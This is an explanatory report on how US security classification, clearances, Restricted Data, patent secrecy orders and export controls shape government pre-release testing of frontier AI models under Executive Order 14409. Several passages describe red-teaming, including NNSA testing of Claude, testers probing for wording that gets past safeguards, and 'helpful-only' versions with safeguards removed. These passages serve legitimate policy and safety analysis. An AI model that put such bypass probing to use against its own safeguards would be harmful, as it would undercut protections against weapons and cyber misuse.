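# How security classification affects government review of AI models before release

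## What classification is, and what happens in a government review before release

Security classification is the system the United States government uses to mark information as secret when its disclosure could damage national security, and to restrict it to people the government has cleared. A pre-release review is government testing of an AI model before its developer makes the model available to others. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) formally connected the two in June 2026. It asked developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models and directed those agencies to build a classified benchmark for testing them. A developer may now have no right to learn what the government's test of its model found, or no right to share the findings, even when the test is finished and the model is ready to release.

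Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has been in roughly this position since 2024. That April the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, began to "red-team" Claude, which meant that its experts attacked the model to see whether it would help someone build a weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic would not disclose the findings because the testing was so sensitive. Anthropic later said that after a year of testing in a secure environment, the NNSA kept some information classified but gave the company a shareable list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons. The company could use this list without seeing the secrets behind it. It used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and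 harmless ones. On a few hundred invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Only the NNSA can judge whether the list covers everything that worried the testers.

Sometimes the public learns only that a test took place. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 4.6. The card describes at some length what a panel of outside biologists concluded about the model. According to the next entry, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other government partners spent a week testing whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas. CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department under agreements with developers. The entry doesn't give the result or explain why it was left out. Classification is one possible explanation,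 but readers can't distinguish it from an ordinary promise not to publish.

### The three levels and the people who may classify

Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order, as Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The rules relevant here are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees. It allows three levels, and they differ by the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak:

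- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

Only an original classification authority can classify information for the first time. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates hold this power, and they can delegate it in writing to a named person or post. Nobody at an AI company holds it. If a contractor's employee produces something that seems to need classifying, the employee must protect it and pass it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

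Most documents are classified derivatively, which means that someone repeats or summarises information that is already classified and carries the marking over to the new document. Suppose an official decides that scores on a certain cyber benchmark are Secret. The agency records the decision in a classification guide, a written list of which facts about a programme are classified, at what level and for how long. From then on, every analyst who puts such a score in a report marks it Secret. The analyst needs training but not original classification authority, and does not reassess the harm that disclosure could cause. One decision can therefore determine the classification of hundreds of later evaluation results, including results for models that did not exist when the official made it.

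Two further rules matter for AI testing. The first requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to move a small classified part into an addendum so that the rest can circulate. This makes an unclassified summary possible. Under the second, an official who cannot name an earlier declassification date sets it ten years ahead, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a ten-year marking will usually outlast any commercial interest in the model.

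### Clearances and need-to-know

A person may see classified information only after meeting three conditions. An agency must have found them eligible, which in practice means a background investigation and a clearance at the right level. They must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know the particular information, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on one company's model is not entitled to read about a competitor's. For exceptionally vulnerable information, a few department heads can also set up special access programmes, which require more than an ordinary clearance at the right level.

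A company also needs a facility clearance, which, despite its name, covers the whole company. The company cannot apply on its own; a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. The government then vets the senior managers and examines foreign ownership. If the company will keep classified material on its own premises, the government must also approve the rooms and computers. Agencies ordinarily clear only US citizens, which rules out a developer's foreign researchers, however senior they are.

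The developer's employees who hold security clearances may not be the ones who can act on the findings. A security chief can learn in a briefing exactly how the model failed, but not be allowed to explain it to the uncleared engineers who would have to fix it.

### Secrets that are not classified information

Nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, is a special case because the Act makes it secret without any official's decision. Much of what passes between a developer and the government is confidential for reasons other than classification. Examples include trade secrets, which belong to companies, and controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect.

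| Kind | What makes it secret | Who may see it | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An official's decision | Cleared people who have signed an agreement and need to know | The government |
| Restricted Data | The Atomic Energy Act, whoever produces the information | Suitably cleared people who need to know | The Energy Department |
| CUI | A law, regulation or government-wide policy | People with a lawful government purpose; no clearance needed | The agency responsible |
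| Trade secret | Its commercial value and the owner's efforts to protect it | Whomever the owner chooses, usually under contract | The owner |

The government can keep a document from the public even if it is unclassified. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework for the new reviews, although the framework itself was unclassified. The benchmarks and the threshold were classified. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

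Executive Order 14409 also protects the developer by making government access subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. An evaluation report can contain both a classified score and trade secrets about the model's design. In that case, neither the government nor the developer could publish the whole report on its own authority.

### What a review tests

Reviewers assess what a model could help a hostile user do, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. The government said in May 2026 that its tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The NNSA's work also covers nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14409 is narrower. Its review is for "covered frontier models", a category defined by cyber capability alone.

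In a cyber test, the model typically has to find flaws in software or write code that exploits them. Biological tests are harder to score because nobody will carry out a dangerous procedure to see if it works. One substitute is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not. In Anthropic's virology trial for Opus 4.6, participants had three days to write a protocol, and the company counted the critical failures in each one. Those using the model averaged 6.6. Anthropic had set 1.8 as the threshold above which it could rule out the level of danger it was testing for, so the model passed on this measure. Outside virologists can see this threshold and dispute it, but they cannot see the government's cyber threshold, which officials share with developers only "as appropriate", in words quoted by The Next Web.

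Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Testers look for wording that gets past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why safeguards need tests separate from capability tests. The two products have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is on general release, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. Testers therefore learn more about what the model can do from Mythos, and more about what the public can get out of it from Fable.

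### What access the testers need

The simplest arrangement is an interface through which testers send prompts to the developer's computers and read the replies. The developer discloses little this way, but the testers' questions go to a private company's machines, and they cannot send a classified question there unless the government has approved those machines for it. This is presumably one reason the NNSA worked in a secure environment. Axios reported that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use.

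When a finished model refuses to design a toxin, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the capability or its safeguards are blocking an answer that a cleverer prompt might later get past them. Developers therefore keep a version without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to supply the government with models whose guardrails were limited or absent, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024.

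If an agency had the model's weights, it could run the model on its own classified network, retrain it and study its internal workings, and neither questions nor answers would leave the building. This is technically the cleanest arrangement for classified testing, but it requires the company to hand over the most valuable thing it owns. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Executive Order 14409 refers only to "access" and does not specify which kind.

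### The testing bodies

CAISI is the civilian agency that developers usually deal with. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which has members from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The group's findings may therefore rest on information from several agencies, each of which has its own secrets.

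**The National Security Agency** (NSA) breaks codes and intercepts communications for the Defense Department. Under the 2026 order, its director consults other officials and then decides which models are covered. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He names no source, but the claim is consistent with the NSA's role under the order. He also claims that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to red-team top models, which is hard to reconcile with the work of CAISI and the NNSA, at least outside cybersecurity.

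**The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency** (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It helps design the review and advises the NSA's director on which models to cover. Its other task under the order is to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury also has a leading role, which surprised some observers. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested, according to PPC Land, that the Treasury is one of the few departments whose cybersecurity staff survived recent cuts.

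**The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories**, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, work with the NNSA and employ people who know how weapons are built. These experts can tell whether a model's answer is right, but a written explanation of why may be Restricted Data.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has no power over American releases and depends on developers for early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute tested Mythos 5 even though a US government review had restricted that model to selected American organisations. The article also reported that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

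### Chronology, April 2024 to December 2026

- **April 2024:** The NNSA begins red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order that had required developers of powerful systems to share safety-test results with the government.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview, which can exploit software flaws on its own, to a limited group of organisations.
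- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing before release.
- **22 May 2026:** The White House shelves a draft order with a 90-day review period after industry objections, PPC Land reports.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, recounts; Brennan Center (2026) calls the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreign users.
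- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to a few organisations the government has vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).
- **1 July 2026:** Anthropic restores Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **3 August 2026:** The White House says the review framework is complete and declines to publish it.
- **1 September 2026:** Anthropic publishes its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
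- **15 September 2026:** Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy has produced 132 pages, almost entirely redacted.
- **Early November 2026:** The administration declines to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
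- **5 December 2026:** Anthropic and OpenAI say jointly that their researchers have found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- **6 December 2026:** VandeHei reports that the administration has asked developers to pause work that could help break encryption, and has rejected or pulled back several models.

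## Deciding whether information about a private model can be classified

An official who wants to classify a fact about a company's AI model must meet four conditions in Executive Order 13526. The order was still in force in August 2026, when Michael Thomas, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), named it as the source of the classification rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). The conditions are:

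1. An original classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official reasonably expects that disclosure could damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Whether information about a private model can be classified depends mostly on ownership and control, because the developer usually pays for the model, trains it and keeps it on its own computers. The subject categories rarely prevent classification. They include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. A test showing that a model can break into a power company's network would fit at least two categories. Foreign government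 information is another category, and the order presumes that leaking it damages national security. If the UK's AI Security Institute shared its results on a model in confidence, American officials could therefore classify them with little further justification.

The damage condition covers only harm to national security, which the order defines as the national defence or foreign relations of the United States. A result that would only alarm a developer's customers does not qualify. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified. Under the order, this rule creates no right that a court will enforce, so a developer can quote it in a letter to the agency, and probably should, but cannot sue over it.

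### Purposes the order rules out

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection in the interest of national security.

President Reagan's 1982 executive order on classification contained the same bans. They are weaker than a developer might hope because they depend on the official's purpose. If an agency marks one company's scores Secret a week before a rival's launch, the marking is lawful as long as the official had a real security reason, even though the rival benefits. To show a breach, the company would need evidence of the official's purpose, and that evidence may be classified.

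The ban on delay covers the release of information, not products. An agency that asks a developer to hold back a chatbot for three weeks has not obviously delayed the release of any information. The developer of an open-weight model has a stronger argument that the ban applies, because the weights it publishes for anyone to download are information. It would still have to show that the agency used classification to cause the delay.

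Section 1.7 also protects basic scientific research from classification if it is "not clearly related to the national security". This should cover a paper on how language models store facts. A paper on training models to find software flaws is at greater risk of being classified, although the word "clearly" favours the researcher in a doubtful case.

The same section helps the government by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the order's conditions. For example, a government list of models designated as covered frontier models, combined with their public benchmark scores, might let a reader estimate the secret threshold. An agency could try to classify the list on that ground. It could not use the compilation rule to classify a list that a journalist had put together independently, because the ownership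 condition would still apply.

An official who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classifies information in breach of the order faces sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal. People authorised to hold the information can also challenge its classification within the agency.

### Applying the conditions item by item

A "yes" in this table means the information can meet the ownership condition. To classify it, an official must still identify a subject category it fits and describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

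| Information | Who produces it | Can the government classify it under the order? | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer | No, unless the government acquires an interest in them or they incorporate classified information | Settled for weights that only the developer holds; disputed for a copy lent to an agency |
| The developer's own test results | The developer | No, unless the developer did the work for the government or the results reveal something already classified | Mostly settled |
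| Government test questions | The government | Yes | Settled |
| The threshold for a covered frontier model | The government | Yes | Settled |
| Government results on a private model | The government, using the developer's model | Yes, as far as the government's own findings go | Disputed if the developer reaches the same result independently |
| A flaw the government found | The government, in the developer's product | Yes, on the same basis | Disputed if the developer finds the same flaw independently |
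| A finding the model itself produced | Whoever ran the model | Yes if an agency ran it or paid for the work; no if the developer ran it for itself | Disputed for joint work |

Classifying the test questions and the threshold is easy to justify because officials write them. Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process", but that phrase does not make every fact about the process classified. Officials still need a separate justification for classifying the date of a test or the fact that it happened.

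Further training can change whether a model's weights can be classified. If an agency retrained a borrowed copy on secret intelligence reports, the government would have produced the new weights, and they would incorporate classified information. The status of the developer's original weights would not change.

It is harder to decide whether test results can be classified. The order defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated", so a Secret marking on an NSA report covers the finding as well as the document. A cleared employee who reads the report cannot disclose the finding, even in other words. If the developer's own staff, who have seen nothing classified, discover the same weakness in their own test, the company owns and produced that knowledge. On the order's wording, the government cannot classify it, although an agency may well argue that publishing it would confirm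 the secret result. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI model.

A classified briefing can therefore reduce a developer's freedom. The eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification*, part of the federal security rules for cleared contractors, covers information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract. Such information is eligible for classification only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already been given. The government must also own or control it at least partly, or have had it produced. If a company designs its cyber tests after seeing the government's version, the government could claim that the results incorporate what the company saw. It would be sensible for the company to record its own results before any briefing and to keep its test designers from attending.

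A contractor must protect work that seems to need classifying and hand it over for a decision. This duty can trap a cautious contractor, but the same rule lets the contractor keep marking the work as proprietary while it waits.

The order has no special category for findings that a model produced, so the sensible approach is to ask who ran the model and for whom. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 plainly fall under cryptology, one of the listed subjects. But if the companies' researchers found them on company time, the government cannot classify them based on their subject alone.

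### Whether lending a model gives the government control

The main dispute is whether a developer puts a model "under the control" of the government by giving an agency access to it or a copy of its weights. If so, the ownership condition is met, and officials could classify information that the developer regards as its own.

Executive Order 13526 does not define "control". Its predecessor, *Executive Order 12958*, used the same four conditions for classification and defined control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. On that reading, an agency would control its own test report but not the architecture of a model that somebody else built.

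The Department of Defense's security manual, *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012, last changed in January 2025), similarly restricts the classification of research that a contractor or individual carries out independently, without access to related classified information. Officials may not classify the product of such research unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it or the researcher asks for it to be classified. If the researcher refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no interest, the information stays unclassified. The manual is relevant because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

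When a company shows NASA proprietary information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1203.405* (1979) lets NASA examine it for classification. If NASA declines to support a company's proposal but thinks the contents would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", it must tell the company why, if it can, and ask the company to protect the proposal while another agency considers it. If NASA can't find an interested agency, it tells the company that the proposal is outside NASA's jurisdiction for classification and should be sent to ISOO. The rule suggests that showing a document to an agency is not enough to bring it under government control.

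The government has arguments for classification too. If an agency keeps a set of weights on its own classified network and decides who may open them, it controls that copy in the ordinary sense of the word. The Defense Department's manual is written for contractors' independent research and bids, so an AI company with no defence contract may not fit its definitions. The manual also doesn't protect work from classification if the developer had access to related classified information, which it may have received in an earlier round of testing. Courts have usually deferred to the executive on classification.

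The developer has the stronger argument, mainly because the opposite view has implausible consequences. Classification applies to information, not to a single copy of it. If lending weights made them classifiable, the identical weights on the company's own servers could also become Secret, and most of its engineers would no longer be allowed to use them. It is hard to believe that a voluntary programme was meant to work that way. Executive Order 14409 also makes access subject to intellectual-property protections and limits on use.

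Even if the developer won the dispute completely, the government could still classify what its own testers found. The dispute matters for what the developer hands over, and the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own red-teaming. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by having the access agreement state that the government acquires no ownership or control of the weights or of anything the company supplies. The dispute will matter more if agencies routinely hold weights, as they would under Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require developers to give an NSA centre access to the weights 21 days before release.

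The order's sanctions for disclosure are also limited to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. A company outside those groups cannot be sanctioned under the order, though criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act may still apply to it.

### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Different rules apply to nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has removed from the category. It has no ownership requirement, so a private person can create Restricted Data, which lawyers call "born secret".

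The government tested this idea in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons. The magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the editors refused, the government sued.

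Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its right to publish, but that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear annihilation. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found this case different because those papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against printing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here.

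A researcher working for the defence then found a weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government said that it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, three days after an appeals court heard the case. The government dropped its suit the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

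No appeals court has ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. United States v. Progressive, which is usually cited as proof that the government can stop a private person from publishing, produced only a trial judge's preliminary ruling. That ruling blocked publication for six months, until the government abandoned the case.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider whether Congress could pass a similar law for AI research. They conclude it would be a classic prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect training algorithms to have some First Amendment protection, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think weights probably have none, because they resemble object code,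 the form of a program that a computer runs. An appeals court declined to treat object code as speech in *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, but that decision is not binding, so the status of weights is unsettled. They also think a new scheme of this kind would need an act of Congress.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data has no exception for text written by a machine, so it can cover a model's output. If a developer asks its own model detailed questions about nuclear bomb design and the answers are right, the developer may have created Restricted Data on an uncleared computer and may be unable to tell. Whether a model's synthesis of public sources counts is unsettled, but the government argued that Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb contained Restricted Data even though he had worked from unclassified sources. This risk is a good reason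 to leave the most detailed tests of a model's nuclear knowledge to the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar a private inventor who has applied for a patent from disclosing the invention. If the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. The invention need not be classified. Under the Department of Defense manual, officials mark an application as classified only if its contents warrant it, and otherwise treat it as controlled unclassified information.

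Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the NSA two. Only 94 were the type used for classified inventions, while 145 were the type used for export-controlled inventions. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gave a more recent total of 6,543.

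The secrecy orders that most resemble a restriction on a private AI company are what the patent office calls "John Doe" orders, which it imposes on inventors whose work had no government support. There were 39 new ones in the 2017 fiscal year, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and 18 in 2025, according to the video. In 2013 the Federation suggested that these orders might be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, but it knew of nobody who had brought one.

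A secrecy order lasts one year, and the government can renew it for a year at a time, as PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms* describes. The government renews most orders year after year. The Invention Secrecy Act provides compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. Once the patent office has said that it would otherwise grant the patent, the inventor can claim compensation, first from the agency that requested the order. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and face prosecution.

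The Invention Secrecy Act is of limited use in a pre-release review because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. If a developer keeps its training methods as trade secrets, the government can't use the Act to impose a secrecy order on them. If the developer has applied to patent a method, an order could stop it from publishing a paper about the method or releasing code that reveals it. Letting customers use a model trained with the method is less likely to breach the order, since they see only the model's answers.

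### Contracts and nondisclosure agreements

A developer can also agree to keep information secret. The nondisclosure agreements that cleared employees sign can restrict them more than classification does. The Defense Department keeps the signed forms for 50 years. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for review as he had agreed to do. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits from the book, even though the government did not claim in the case that it contained anything classified.

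A company that accepts a classified contract takes on wider duties. The contract comes with a specification listing which elements are classified. Under the eCFR text, the contracting agency makes the final decision on the specification, though it may allow the company to advise on the drafting. Because work under the contract is produced for the government, test results may meet the ownership condition even if the company could have published them had it run the same tests for itself. When the contract ends, the company must return what the government supplied and anything it owed the government, though it can usually keep copies for two years.

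Before testing starts, a developer should find out whether it is lending the government a model or performing a contract, though the two can look identical to the engineers involved.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and where it may go, but they don't make it classified. Two American engineers can discuss an export-controlled model without security clearances. They may be barred from discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office, because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

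The Commerce Department can impose an export control quickly by sending one company a confidential letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It restricted two Anthropic models this way in June 2026. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis was doubtful. A chatbot user receives answers but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The department has said in the past that merely potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

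The department will probably respond by citing distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to source code. Handing over the weights themselves probably does count as a release, but no control category for them is in force. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have created one, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

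Export rules might also cover a model's individual answers if they contain technical data on something the rules already control, such as a weapon component. Just Security argues that the exporter would then be the company that built and deployed the model and gave the user access, and that the user would only be the recipient.

Export controls generally do not cover software that its maker has already distributed widely. Classification has no such exemption, since a leak does not declassify information and cleared staff must keep protecting it after newspapers publish it. Export control is still the more obvious power for an agency that wants to keep a private model out of foreign hands, and the Defense Department's manual suggests it to officials who have decided that a company's research cannot be classified.

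## Taking a model through the 2026 United States procedure

Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes this procedure in a few paragraphs and leaves the detail to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They had until 1 August 2026 to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers.

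The order requires those agencies to consult the director of NIST but never mentions CAISI, although the main developers already had testing agreements with it. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Sharing models with CAISI may not count as taking part in the new review.

Section 3 also has no step at which the government approves or rejects a model. It provides for access but does not specify what happens if the model does badly.

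### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

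OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed the draft, The Next Web reported, and industry had sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version, so the companies have largely worked from memory since. Public accounts of the framework therefore depend on anonymous people's recollections.

| Item | Classified? | Who has seen it |
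|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Anyone |
| The voluntary framework | No, but unpublished | Officials, and companies at the August meeting |
| The benchmark | Yes | Officials; developers may receive assessments "as appropriate" |
| The threshold for a covered frontier model | Yes | Officials |
| The list of trusted partners | Not stated | No public list exists |

Companies outside the meeting have complained most. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a source as saying that only a handful of firms attended. Smaller developers worry that the largest ones are shaping rules to favour their own products. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) asked the President in September to publish the framework. ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable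 federal rules for advanced AI. Conner found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit has so far obtained very little of it.

### Deciding whether to ask

A developer first decides whether to ask if its model is covered. The order gives this determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, designates individual models, or both. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, attributes the final determination to the director, and a developer should probably plan on that basis.

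Because the benchmark is secret, developers whose models have significant cyber skills should expect to have to ask the government whether their models meet it, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. A company can measure how well its model breaks into computers, but it has no government figure to compare the result with. Its own risk scale may be the best substitute. OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the NSA is unlikely to have set its own threshold higher.

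The framework may have made it harder to tell whether a model is covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August, citing people briefed on the framework, that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either of the last two terms. The definition also looks broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, because a national security risk could also come from biology. One of Axios' sources summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean". OpenAI or Anthropic can work with that, but a company six months behind them cannot tell whether its model is state of the art, and the answer may change whenever a competitor releases a model.

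The drawback of asking is that it reveals that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. If officials answer yes and the developer then declines the review, they will notice. The order sets no penalty for not asking, but officials could still conclude after the launch that the model is dangerous, when withdrawing it would disrupt every customer. Asking is probably the safer choice for a company whose own tests show that its model is strong at hacking.

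Timing is also awkward. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", but officials at the August meeting reportedly wanted companies to submit models as close to release as possible. It is therefore sensible to ask early and submit the model close to release. However, a model that falls below the threshold in March may pass it after two more months of training, and the order does not specify how long an answer remains valid. It also sets no deadline for the NSA to reply. The 30 days cover only access, so any wait for a designation adds to them.

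The framework leaves out open models, so a developer that plans to publish its weights apparently doesn't need to ask whether its model is covered. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports this exemption. According to Axios, the framework explicitly says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The order has no such exemption.

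The exclusion gives developers an odd incentive to release open weights, since they can avoid the review by choosing the one form of release that nobody can reverse. It also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Even so, some companies that work with open weights dislike the exclusion. They told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and they do not know whether they could volunteer for a review.

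Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the red-teaming benchmarks classified while publishing a screen based on computing power or capability, which officials would update. Developers could then tell whether to expect a review without learning any test questions. The screen would catch some models that turn out to be harmless, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of giving developers this notice.

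### Counting the 30 days

Many news reports describe the window as the 30 days before a model's public release. For example, California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* places the window before "a full public release", and Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places it before models are "released more broadly".

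The order does not support this. The Federal Register text allows the government at most 30 days of access before the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The period is therefore counted back from the release to trusted partners, which comes before the public release. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm Latham & Watkins read the order this way, as does the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

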